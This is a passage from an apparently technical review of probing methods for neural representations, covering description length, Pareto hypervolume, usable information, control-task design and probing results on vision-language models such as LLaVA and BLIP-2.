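This measure counts only the loss above the target, so it stops growing once the probe reaches the target. A simpler version is the number of examples the probe needs to get there. With a target of 0.1, that was about 238,000 words for layer 1 and 475,000 for layer 2, while layer 0 did not reach the target with the data available. With only 461 words, the result is that no layer has reached the target yet, which is more useful than a premature ranking. The result still depends on the probe and how researchers train it, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge.

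Description length also does not explain why probes do better on layer 1 than on layer 2. Words are easier to recognise on layer 1, which shortens the code for real tags too.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Pimentel and colleagues argue in *Pareto Probing* that accuracy and simplicity are separate goals and that researchers should report the trade-off between them. Researchers who consider only accuracy end up doing ordinary tagging research, where the goal is the most accurate system, whatever representation it starts from. One-hot vectors have the advantage if only simplicity counts, because a very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity.

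Pareto probing trains many different probes on each representation and plots each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form the Pareto frontier. Suppose four probes have complexities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and accuracies of 0.80, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.92, respectively. The probe with complexity 0.6 is not Pareto optimal because the one with complexity 0.5 is simpler and more accurate.

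The Pareto hypervolume summarises the frontier as the area beneath it. If the remaining probes have complexities $c_1 < \dots < c_K$ and accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_K$, and complexity can't exceed $c_{K+1} = 1$, the area is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,(c_{k+1} - c_k)$$

In the example this is $0.80 \times 0.3 + 0.90 \times 0.4 + 0.92 \times 0.1$, or 0.69. A representation scores high if simple probes already do well on it. Pimentel and colleagues recommend also showing the whole curve, because a single number again hides the trade-off.

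They measure the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's size. Neither allows a fair comparison between linear and MLP probes, so for that they measure how well a probe can memorise. In the label-shuffled version, they shuffle the labels among the tokens at random, retrain the probe and record its accuracy on the training set:

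$$\text{complexity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_{\pi(i)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the random shuffle, $\hat{y}_i$ is the retrained probe's prediction for token $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when its two sides match. The score measures how many arbitrary labels the probe can fit.

The fully shuffled version also scrambles the words before they enter the network, so the probe can't use regular patterns in the vectors of real sentences to tell tokens apart. It measures how well the probe memorises input without syntax. On English dependency parsing, probes memorised much less of the scrambled text than of real sentences, so part of the capacity measured by the label-shuffled version comes from the structure of the input. Scrambling makes no difference to vectors that ignore context.

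Label-shuffled complexity depends on the representation as well as the probe. FastText gives every "the" the same vector, so no probe can fit different random labels to different occurrences of the word. Probes on fastText therefore look simpler than the same probes on BERT, which raises fastText's hypervolume on tagging.

### Easy and hard tasks

Pimentel and colleagues compared representations in five languages on tagging, arc labelling and dependency parsing. In arc labelling, the probe receives a word and its grammatical parent and predicts the relation between them. In dependency parsing, the program builds a whole tree from the probe's answers, rather than just predicting separate edges. The team trained 50 probes, with zero to five hidden layers, for each combination of language, representation and task. The table gives the hypervolume under the label-shuffled measure, first for fastText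 and then for multilingual BERT.

| Language | Tagging | Arc labelling | Dependency parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.51 |
| Basque | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 0.45 |
| Turkish | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.35 / 0.39 |
| Marathi | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.27 / 0.25 |

On tagging, BERT had little or no advantage, and simple probes did about as well as complex ones. With the nuclear norm as the measure of complexity, either fastText or one-hot vectors even beat BERT at every level in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This is probably because the task is too easy. A dictionary that gives each word its most frequent tag was right for 86 per cent of English words, and a similar one for pairs of words got 68 per cent of arc labels right.

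Parsing produced a clear trade-off between accuracy and complexity and a wider gap between BERT and fastText. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should probe for harder properties. Their results support this well in English, Finnish and Basque, but in Turkish the gap grew only from 0.03 on arc labels to 0.04 on parsing, and in Marathi fastText was still ahead. A harder task leaves more room for context to help, but a network's representations won't necessarily provide that help.

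### Information that a given probe can use

Description length and Pareto probing both reward representations from which probes learn easily. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make ease of extraction part of the definition of information. They begin with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of functions that someone may use to make predictions, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average loss that any function in the family can achieve:

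$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in that uncertainty compared with having no input:

$$\text{usable information} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

For example, let $X$ be two coin tosses and let $Y$ be whether they match. An MLP can learn this rule, so $X$ holds 1 bit of usable information about $Y$ for MLP probes. A linear probe can do no better than guessing, so $X$ holds 0 bits for linear probes. If a network computes a third number that is 1 when the tosses match and 0 otherwise, a linear probe can use it to predict $Y$, and the usable information for linear probes rises to 1 bit.

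Processing can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because a feature created by processing only makes existing information easier to use. The definition of usable information therefore avoids a problem with mutual information, which is the same for every representation from which the sentence can be recovered.

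Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of an estimate from $N$ examples. For typical families, the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. The limit is larger for families that can fit random labels more easily. Large probes therefore need more data for a reliable estimate, even though the quantity they estimate is closer to mutual information.

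A limitation is that each result applies only to a particular family of probes. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how a network stores a property, and deliberately avoid saying which family is correct. A researcher who finds 0.2 bits with linear probes has measured how much information linear probes can extract from the vectors, and an MLP may extract more.

### What a representation adds to the word

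Conditional probing applies this idea to the problem of word identity. If $B$ is a baseline, such as the word's own non-contextual vector, and $R$ is the representation, the measure is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R)$$

Researchers estimate it from the held-out losses of two probes, one given only $B$ and the other given $B$ and $R$ together.

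The older method, which subtracts the score of a probe on $B$ from that of a probe on $R$, can go badly wrong when $B$ and $R$ hold different information. Suppose that nouns and verbs are equally common and that the word determines the tag for 90 per cent of tokens. The other 10 per cent are tokens of words like "play", each as likely to be a noun as a verb. Suppose also that a representation gives the tag for these ambiguous tokens and is blank for the rest.

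| Input to the probe | Uncertainty left | Information about the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.1 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Representation alone | 0.9 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Word and representation | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Subtracting the separate scores gives $0.1 - 0.9$, or −0.8 bits, as if the representation made prediction worse. Conditional probing gives $0.1 - 0$, or 0.1 bits, which is exactly what the representation adds. In practice, the gain from a control function has the same weakness as subtracting separate scores, because researchers calculate it from separately trained probes.

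On ELMo, supplying the word removed much of the first contextual layer's lead on parts of speech. Hewitt and colleagues found no such change for properties further from grammar. The first layer's lead on sentence sentiment was 0.05 bits by the older method and 0.04 bits with the word supplied. Its lead on recognising names of people, places and organisations was 0.01 bits either way.

In RoBERTa, supplying the word reduced the differences between layers for dependency relations as well as parts of speech. The curves for names and sentiment did not change. Word identity had therefore distorted the comparison of layers mainly for grammatical properties.

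Conditional probing removes the benefit of memorising single words, but not of memorising combinations of words. An untrained network's vectors carry traces of the neighbouring words, so they too should provide some information beyond the word itself. To show that a network learned the extra information, researchers would have to run the same test on an untrained copy.

Usable information also does not measure how many examples the probe needs, because its definition assumes the best function in the family. Hewitt and colleagues suggest combining conditional probing with description length to measure how efficiently a probe learns what the representation adds beyond the word itself.

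| Measure | Question | Requirements | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | How much better does a probe do on real labels than on arbitrary ones? | Items that recur and a second probe | Why a probe that does well on both tasks is accurate |
| Description length | How many bits does it take to convey the labels and the probe? | Probes trained on growing amounts of data, or a prior over the weights | Whether the code is short because of grammar or because words are easy to recognise |
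| Pareto hypervolume | How accurate are probes at each level of complexity? | Dozens of probes and a measure of complexity with an upper limit | How much of the accuracy comes from the word alone |
| Conditional usable information | What does the representation add to a baseline for one family of probes? | A baseline vector, a stated family and enough data | Whether training produced the addition, and how quickly a probe can learn it |

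## How should a control task be designed for current language models?

A control task must assign its random labels according to whatever the probe could use as a shortcut in place of the property under study. Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiments assigned them by word, because the same words recur in training and test sentences. Recent studies probe language models for other properties, such as whether a reasoning step can lead to the right answer, and the easiest shortcut there may be a token's position, the last word of a prompt or a short list of possible answers. If researchers assign the random labels by the wrong feature, the control probe scores low and selectivity looks high, even though the real probe may have used an untested shortcut.

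### Words and pieces of words

For part-of-speech tagging, the word is still the obvious unit for a control task. Aduah and Meyer (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025) built a word-type control task for MasakhaPOS, a collection of tagged text in African languages. They trained MLP probes with 50 hidden units on every layer of seven language models, in Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin.

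Selectivity was positive at every layer in all the languages except Igbo. Aduah and Meyer link this to the low tagging accuracy for Igbo found in earlier work, and to the scarcity of related languages in the models' training data. The ceiling on control accuracy could also contribute. A perfect memoriser scores higher on the control in a language that repeats a small vocabulary than in one that builds long words that rarely recur, so selectivity is lower in the first language for reasons unrelated to the models. Comparing each language's control accuracy with its own ceiling would help separate the two explanations.

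Language models also split many words into pieces, and Aduah and Meyer gave the probe only the vector of a word's first piece. Their models read text in both directions, so this vector can carry information about the rest of the word. In a model that reads only from left to right, the vector can't carry that information, so two words that begin with the same piece would be hard to tell apart. This would raise selectivity by hurting the control more than the real task, because such words may well share a part of speech but will rarely share a random label. Using the last piece's vector avoids this problem.

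Aduah and Meyer built no control for recognising names of people, places and organisations, because a name can cover several words and it isn't obvious how to label such spans at random. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, avoided this problem by keeping only the words inside names and labelling each word separately as part of a person, organisation or location. Each word type can then be assigned a random class as usual, but the probe no longer has to find where a name begins and ends. For classifying whole news articles by topic, Aduah and Meyer used an untrained network as the baseline instead of a control task. They could not explain why some layers of the trained models scored below this baseline in Luganda.

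### Positions in a chain of thought

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied which representations in such a chain are useful for solving the question. They copied the representation of each token in the chain into a second run, in which the same model was told to answer directly. They labelled the representation "recovering" if the second run then gave the right answer and "failed" if it did not. They did this for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, and trained linear probes to predict the label from the representation alone.

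Earlier positions in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so the most likely shortcut for a probe is to estimate how far along the chain a token is. Giving each word a random label would not control for this, so Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls around position.

The origin control gives each position one fixed random label. For example, it might label every representation at position 10 as recovering and every one at position 11 as failed, whatever the question. The overall share labelled as recovering is the same as in the real task, and a probe can predict the random labels only by recognising the position.

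The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the representations at the same position. If 30 per cent of the representations at position 10 were labelled "recovering", 30 per cent still are after the shuffle, but those labels are now assigned to questions at random. A probe can then gain accuracy only by learning how often the "recovering" label occurs at each position.

The study scores its probes by AUROC rather than accuracy because only 17 per cent of the representations in LLaMA and 28 per cent in Qwen were recovering. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering representation above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the 25 tasks, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

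| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The origin control measures how well a probe could score by recognising positions if position completely determined the label. The score is only about 0.6, so a linear probe recognises positions too poorly to reach scores around 0.8 that way. The within-position control measures how much a probe can gain from the actual differences between positions, which is only 0.03 to 0.05 above guessing. This gives an estimate of how much the shortcut contributes to the real task, which an ordinary control task does not provide.

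One reason to run both controls is that the origin control can understate the shortcut's strength. Real success rates may change gradually along the chain, so a probe may need only a rough position to use them. Random labels jump from one position to the next, so predicting them takes an exact position. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the within-position control scored higher than the origin control in both LLaMA (0.574 against 0.554) and Qwen (0.592 against 0.539). GSM8K was the only one of the 25 tasks where this happened.

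Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 probes. The weakest case was Qwen on a task about judging causes, where the probe scored 0.524 on the real labels. Its selectivity was 0.042 against the within-position control and −0.021 against the origin control, so there is little sign that this probe found any structure.

Neither control rules out shortcuts other than position. At a given position, one chain may have reached a number and another a comma, and a probe could learn that representations at numbers recover the answer more often. Assigning a random label to each word type would test for this. Some questions may also have far more recovering representations than others, and a probe could learn which kinds of question these are, even though the test questions were not in its training data. Shuffling the real labels within each question would test for that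 shortcut.

The two controls also differ in whether they can test transfer between tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on tasks it had not been trained on, where its average score was 0.663 in LLaMA and 0.630 in Qwen. The origin control can't help explain this transfer, because each task has its own arbitrary position labels and a probe trained on one set cannot predict another. The within-position control keeps any pattern of success rates that the tasks share, so it can test whether position explains the transfer. It scored 0.518 in LLaMA and 0.507 in Qwen, which suggests that position explains very little of the transfer.

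### The colour of objects

A control task can change a study's conclusion, as it did in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026). The paper compares two methods for studying how language models carry out simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, a word's first letter or an object's usual colour. The first adds a function vector to the model's representation to make the model perform the task. This vector is the average representation of prompts with worked examples minus that of prompts without them. The second is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to a representation from an earlier layer and checks whether the right answer is among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

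Across 12 tasks and six models, Nadaf found ten cases in which a function vector produced correct answers although the logit lens could not read them at any layer. To test whether the representations held the answers in a form that the output layer can't read, he trained MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units to predict the answer from the whole vocabulary, again counting a prediction as correct if the answer was in the top ten. Each probe had a control with random answers, and a property counted as decodable only if the score on the real answers was at least 0.10 and selectivity was at least 0.05.

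On object colour, the probes scored between 0.824 and 0.882, but the controls scored higher in all six models.

| Model | Probe, real colours | Probe, random colours | Selectivity | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.824 | 0.882 | −0.059 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.882 | 0.956 | −0.074 | 0.388 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.882 | 0.963 | −0.081 | 0.729 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 0.882 | 0.934 | −0.052 | 0.059 |
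| Mistral 7B, base | 0.868 | 0.941 | −0.074 | 0.600 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0.882 | 0.985 | −0.103 | 0.071 |

The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that gets ten guesses can name nearly all of them without using the representation. Nadaf counts the six results as false positives that the control caught. On the study's main question, the MLP probe appeared to find the answer in nine of the ten puzzling cases when judged by the real score alone, but in only five with the control.

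But negative selectivity doesn't show that the colours are missing from the representations. The test allows ten guesses among only eight colours, so no probe could do much better than the control, however clearly the vectors separate red objects from blue ones. Three of the five cases that Nadaf describes as invisible to every decoder are object-colour cases, and for those the MLP probe gives no evidence either way. In the base versions of Gemma and Mistral, the logit lens placed the right colour in its top ten for 73 and 60 per cent of the prompts, though it too may have ranked all the common colours highly. Counting only the probe's first guess would have been a better test.

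The test set was also small, with only 17 of the 85 objects, each in eight differently worded prompts. On Llama's base model, the gap between 0.824 and 0.882 equals one object's share of the score. The first-letter task also had only 17 test words, and its control scored about 0.31, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{0.31 \times 0.69 / 17}$, or 0.11. That is twice the threshold of 0.05. Nadaf also picked the layer with the highest real score in each case and used one random assignment of labels, which makes small positive selectivities easier to obtain by luck. The largest selectivity among the ten puzzling cases, 0.57 for first letters in Gemma's instruct version, is much larger than luck would be likely to produce. The selectivity of 0.11 for capitals in Mistral's instruct version, from a real score of 0.118 against a control score of 0.007, is much less secure.

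Nadaf describes the control as a random shuffle of the mapping from inputs to labels. This description, like the similar one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, omits the requirement that the labelled unit occur in both the training and test sets. In Nadaf's control, "banana" would keep its random colour across all eight prompts, so the labels have the right structure. But each object appears only in training or only in testing, so memorising the training labels cannot improve the probe's test accuracy. Nadaf attributes this split to Hewitt and Liang, but their training and test sentences share most of their words.

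This control measures only how well a probe can guess from the list of likely answers. Such guessing was the relevant shortcut for object colour, so the control was still useful, but it cannot show how much an MLP with 1,024 hidden units can memorise. Guessing may also not be equally easy on the two tasks. Nadaf describes the control as a uniform draw from the set of labels, which would make rare colours more common in training than they are in the real task, and so easier for the control probe to include in its ten guesses.

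### Negative selectivity for syntax

Wang and colleagues found a different problem when they probed two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at 19 training checkpoints. They tested twelve properties and used word-type controls for the seven that involved classification. Two of those seven were dependency length (the direction and distance from a word to its grammatical parent) and dependency depth (the number of steps from a word to the root of the tree). Selectivity was negative for both, in both models and at every checkpoint.

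Their explanation is that a linear probe can easily recognise words from the representations, whereas length and depth depend mostly on the sentence around the word. "Dog" may be next to its parent in one sentence and five words away in another. The control task gives "dog" the same label in both sentences, so it is easier. The negative values reflect this mismatch more than the models themselves, and they do not mean that Pythia ignores syntax.

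The change in selectivity over training is more informative. Selectivity for length and depth rose steadily while scores on the control tasks changed very little, so the rise came from better predictions of the real labels. This is good evidence that training made these properties easier to extract. Researchers could still use a table of each word's most frequent label, or conditional probing, to measure how much of the final score depends on context.

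Wang and colleagues compared the probes with a measure they call Concept Energy. This measures how strongly the gradient of the model's training loss is concentrated along the directions in the representation that a probe relies on, compared with random directions. They then subtract the same quantity for the control probe. They tested whether Concept Energy peaks before the probe's performance rises most steeply. When they measured performance by selectivity, it did for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. When they used the plain probe score, it did for 10 in each. Subtracting the control score made little difference because that score was nearly constant, so it barely changed where the performance curve was steepest.

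The control mattered more within Concept Energy itself. Training part-of-speech probes on 1/64 of the data raised the real probe's peak to about three times its original height (the median of three layers). After subtracting the control, the peak was only 6 per cent higher than with all the data. The control had removed an effect of the probe's small training set that a reader could have mistaken for a property of the language model.

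### When training and test items do not overlap

In a type-disjoint split, no word or other labelled unit appears in both training and test data, so a probe gains nothing from memorising the labels of the training units. A control task for that unit is therefore unnecessary, since it would only measure guessing, for the same reason as with label shuffling. However, the probe can still use other shortcuts that the split does not remove.

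The other five properties in the study by Wang and colleagues show what happens to selectivity under such a split. They are statistics of short token sequences, such as the logarithm of a token's probability given the token before it. The team split the data so that no sequence occurred in both sets, and gave each sequence a random value as its control. The score for these tasks is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

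where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The control probes scored below 0 throughout training, so selectivity was higher than the real score, and for some tasks it exceeded 1.

Negative scores are to be expected here. On unseen sequences, the control's predictions are unrelated to the random values. If the two have the same average, the expected squared error is the sum of their variances, which gives

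$$R^2 \approx -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

A control probe that always predicts the average scores 0. One that overfits, and whose predictions have a quarter of the variance of the true values, scores −0.25. If the score on the real task is 0.80, selectivity is 0.80 in the first case and 1.05 in the second. Selectivity is therefore higher when the control probe overfits more, which is the opposite of what Hewitt and Liang intended.

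$R^2$ can also be low when a probe's predictions track the true values but are all too high or too low, and this affects real probes too. The average log-probability of a single token was −6.93, but the probe's constant term could move only about 1.5 during training. In the larger Pythia model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the true values, but $R^2$ was −2.87 because they were all too high. Subtracting the average from the targets before training raised $R^2$ to 0.86. If a control probe failed for a reason like this, selectivity would look much better than it should.

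The train-test split also allowed a shortcut. Every token pair in the test set was new, but Wang and colleagues kept only pairs whose tokens had both appeared in training. A pair's conditional probability tends to be higher when its second token is common, so a probe can partly predict the probability from that token alone. To measure this, the control would need to assign a random value to each second token rather than to each pair.

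Their experiment on subject–verb agreement handles the same difficulty better. The probe receives the representation of a sentence up to its main verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. The training and test sets share no sentence openings, but an opening's last token often appears in both. A lookup table that gave the most frequent answer for each last token was right on 84.7 per cent of the test sentences, while always giving the more common answer was right on 66.9 per cent. The team therefore assigned each last token a fixed control label. Conneau and colleagues' tense task had a similar weakness, since the tense could often be predicted from a sentence's other words.

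### A design procedure

1. Name the shortcut. List what might predict the label without the property, such as the word, its position, the last token of the prompt or the overall frequency of the answers. A lookup table for each candidate shows how far it gets on the real task.
2. Fix one random label to each value of the strongest shortcut, in the proportions of the real labels. Keep the assignment the same in training and test data, across different wordings of a prompt, and when changing the amount of data. If the values do not recur in the test set, the control measures only guessing, and a different unit may be needed.
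3. Check the floor and the ceiling. Calculate what guessing and perfect memorisation would score on the control under the chosen metric. If guessing already comes close to the maximum, as with ten guesses among eight colours, change the metric before training any probes.
4. Repeat the draw. Suppose that "the" makes up 5 per cent of all tokens and that a label has a probability of 13 per cent. Chance in the label of "the" alone then gives the frequency of that label a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{0.13 \times 0.87}$, or 1.7 percentage points. Several draws show whether a small selectivity is larger than this kind of variation.
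5. Report the real score and the control score as well as the difference. A selectivity of −0.06 means one thing when the scores are 0.82 and 0.88 on a task that guessing can solve, and another when they are 0.40 and 0.46 on a task that depends on context.

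## What have probes shown about vision-language models?

Vision-language models take images and text as input, and most recent ones answer in text. Probes have shown that the vectors inside these models often hold visual details that the models' answers get wrong, such as the species of a flower or the number of objects in a picture. It is less clear what happens to those details before the model answers. A study that probed each part of several models concluded that the language component loses them, but its control, which used shuffled labels, cannot test that conclusion. Other experiments suggest that much of the information survives.

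### The parts of a vision-language model

A typical vision-language model has three parts. The vision encoder divides an image into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each one. The projector converts these vectors into a form that a language model can take as input. The language model, or decoder, receives the converted vectors and a question, and generates an answer token by token. Developers usually start with an encoder and a language model that already work separately, then train the combination on captioned images and instructions (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024, *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*).

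Several of the studies below examine LLaVA-1.5, an open model. Its encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and its projector is a small MLP. The decoder receives 576 patch vectors for each image. BLIP-2, another open model, has a small transformer as its projector.

The decoder's last step has the same form as a linear probe with one class for each token in the vocabulary. It classifies the last layer's vector at the last token of the prompt, which *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) calls $h$. If a linear probe on $h$ can name flowers that the model gets wrong, the information is available in $h$, but the model's weights don't turn it into the right word.

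Researchers can probe vectors from the encoder, the projector, and the decoder at every layer and position. The encoder usually receives no text, so its vectors can't depend on the question. In the decoder, the image normally comes before the question, so only the later positions can combine the two.

A probe's score depends heavily on which token position it reads. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on LLaVA-1.5's last layer to distinguish 102 species of flower. At the first position, which comes before the image, the probe scored 0.7 per cent, about chance. It scored between 17.1 and 25.8 per cent at five positions within the image, and 94.5 per cent at the last token of the prompt. A probe trained on the average of the vectors at all positions scored 96.2 per cent.

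### Early probes of images and captions

Dahlgren Lindström, Björklund and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties*, extended probing tasks from text to pairs of images and captions. They studied VSE++, VSE-C and HAL, three networks that map an image and a caption to vectors in a shared space but do not generate text. They probed the image vector, the caption vector, and the two merged by averaging or by joining them end to end. For comparison, they probed vectors that BERT and GPT-2 produced from the captions alone.

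The photographs came from MS-COCO, a collection with captions and labelled objects. There were three tasks.

- **Object category.** The probe names the kinds of object in the image. For one photograph with 23 labelled objects, the answer is person, cow and umbrella.
- **Number of objects.** The probe predicts how many labelled objects the image contains.
- **Altered caption.** The probe decides whether a caption is the original or a version with its main noun replaced. A program picked the new noun from the same broad category in WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings, so that a "child" holding an umbrella became a "checker" and a "boy" became a "fry".

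The table shows part of the results, with the score of an MLP probe first and that of a linear probe second.

| Vector | Object category | Number of objects | Altered caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.605 | 0.502 |
| HAL, image | 0.799 / 0.730 | 0.674 / 0.633 | 0.533 / 0.510 |
| HAL, caption | 0.826 / 0.648 | 0.625 / 0.611 | 0.730 / 0.737 |
| HAL, averaged | 0.847 / 0.820 | 0.667 / 0.642 | 0.712 / 0.702 |
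| HAL, joined | 0.903 / 0.849 | 0.683 / 0.648 | 0.730 / 0.730 |
| BERT | 0.878 / 0.365 | 0.622 / 0.599 | 0.816 / 0.768 |
| GPT-2 | 0.811 / 0.137 | 0.617 / 0.585 | 0.792 / 0.718 |

The joined vectors scored highest on object category, which suggests that images and captions hold complementary information. But joining also doubles the probe's inputs and so gives it more weights. Averaging adds no weights, and a linear probe on HAL's averaged vectors still scored 0.820, compared with 0.730 for the image and 0.648 for the caption. Merging therefore helps even when the probe is no larger.

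With BERT on the same task, an MLP probe scored 0.878 and a linear probe only 0.365, so the MLP may have learned the task itself. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's work on control tasks here, and consider the linear results "most likely more reliable". But they report no control-task scores, so their comparison of the two kinds of probe doesn't show how much either could memorise.

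The gap could also come from a linear probe that failed to train properly. Captions often name the objects in the picture, so a score of 0.137 on GPT-2 is surprisingly low even for a simple probe. *Cosine Misleads* warns that a probe's accuracy can reflect the size of the numbers in the vectors more than the information in them unless the features are standardised, meaning that each number is rescaled to a common range of variation. Linear probes did work on BERT's vectors for altered captions, so any such problem did not affect every task.

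Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues conclude that visual information does not help detect altered captions, because good language understanding is enough. The scores support this. Joining the image vector to the caption vector did not change HAL's score with an MLP and lowered it by 0.007 with a linear probe. For VSE++ with an MLP, the paper lists a gain of 0.040, but the two scores, 0.739 and 0.743, differ by only 0.004. BERT's lead on this task should be treated with some caution, because the program that altered the captions used BERT to score ten candidates.

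The exception is HAL's image vector, on which an MLP scored 0.533 against a baseline of 0.502. That probe never received the caption, so it can't have detected a word that was out of place. If altered captions are equally common for every kind of photograph, the image holds no information about the answer.

The score of 0.533 could be due to chance. This is more plausible if the test set was small, because 0.533 would be about two standard errors above the baseline with 1,000 captions and about six with 10,000. Alternatively, the program may have altered some captions more easily than others, so that photographs of certain subjects more often came with an altered caption. The linear probe's score of 0.510 and the scores of 0.502 to 0.506 for the other two networks' image vectors are little evidence of a strong pattern of this kind. Under either explanation, 0.533 would not show that the image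 vector encodes whether a caption makes sense. Retraining the probe several times on shuffled labels would have shown how often such a score arises by chance.

### Probing three stages of the same model

*Response Wide Shut* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used probes on seven vision-language models to find out which part of a model causes its mistakes. CLIP, CoCa and ALBEF have no separate decoder, so the study probed only their vision encoders. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NEXT have all three parts: a vision encoder, a projection into the language model, and a decoder. The study first appeared in August 2024, so these models are several generations old.

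The recognition tasks used photographs of everyday objects from Pascal VOC, dog breeds from Stanford Dogs and bird species from CUB, with 15 classes in each. They also used images of everyday objects from PaintSkills, a collection of artificial scenes. PaintSkills also supplied the images for counting one to four objects and for deciding whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another.

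At each of the three stages, the team averaged the vectors for each image and trained a linear probe on the averages. They also asked the model the question in words, gave it a list of possible answers, and matched its reply to the list. The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NEXT.

| Task | Vision encoder | Projector | Decoder, probe | Decoder, text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
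| Everyday objects (Pascal VOC) | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Dog breeds | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Bird species | 90.0 | 85.0 | 22.5 | 18.0 |
| Counting | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Spatial relations | 49.8 | 49.8 | 37.6 | 37.6 |

The model had little trouble with everyday objects at any stage. Accuracy on dog breeds fell by 3.2 points at the projector and by another 49.7 at the decoder. The other models with a decoder showed the same kind of drop on breeds and species, though its size varied. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that vision encoders capture the information needed for most tasks, which is then "lost in the language decoder".

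They also offer the more specific explanation that developers had not trained the projector and decoder together on enough examples of this kind. Only 0.17 per cent of the 665,000 examples used to fine-tune LLaVA concern dog breeds. A larger decoder helped but did not close the gap. LLaVA-NEXT with 34 billion parameters scored 51.3 with the decoder probe and 49.4 in its text answers, compared with 91.0 for the encoder probe.

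The dog-breed questions were also given to Vicuna, a language model, without the images, to test how well a model could do by guessing from the question. Vicuna chose the right breed 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for random guessing among 15 breeds. LLaVA-1.5, which received the images, reached only 19.9 per cent.

### The reversed pattern on spatial relations

For LLaVA-1.5, the order of the stages reversed on spatial relations, with the decoder scoring highest. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 50.2 at the encoder, 51.0 at the projector and 61.0 at the decoder, and 63.0 per cent of its text answers were right. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 50.5, 49.0 and 72.6 at the same stages, and 74.0 per cent of its text answers were right. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the low early scores to the vision encoder. They suggest that the decoder made up for some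 of the loss because about 35 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples involved spatial arrangement.

However, the decoder can't have recovered information that the encoder discarded, because everything it receives about the image comes through the encoder. Without an image, Vicuna scored 25.6 per cent on these questions, where chance is 25. The larger LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.0 per cent correctly, so the encoder's patch vectors must contain a good deal of spatial information that the probe at that stage didn't extract.

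Averaging may be one reason, because it removes the record of which vector came from which part of the image. Another is that the probe was not given the question. In a picture of a dog to the left of a cat, the right answer is "left" if the question asks where the dog is and "right" if it asks where the cat is. If both questions are equally common, a probe that has only the image can at best tell whether the objects are side by side or one above the other, then guess between the two possible answers, which gives 50 per cent accuracy.

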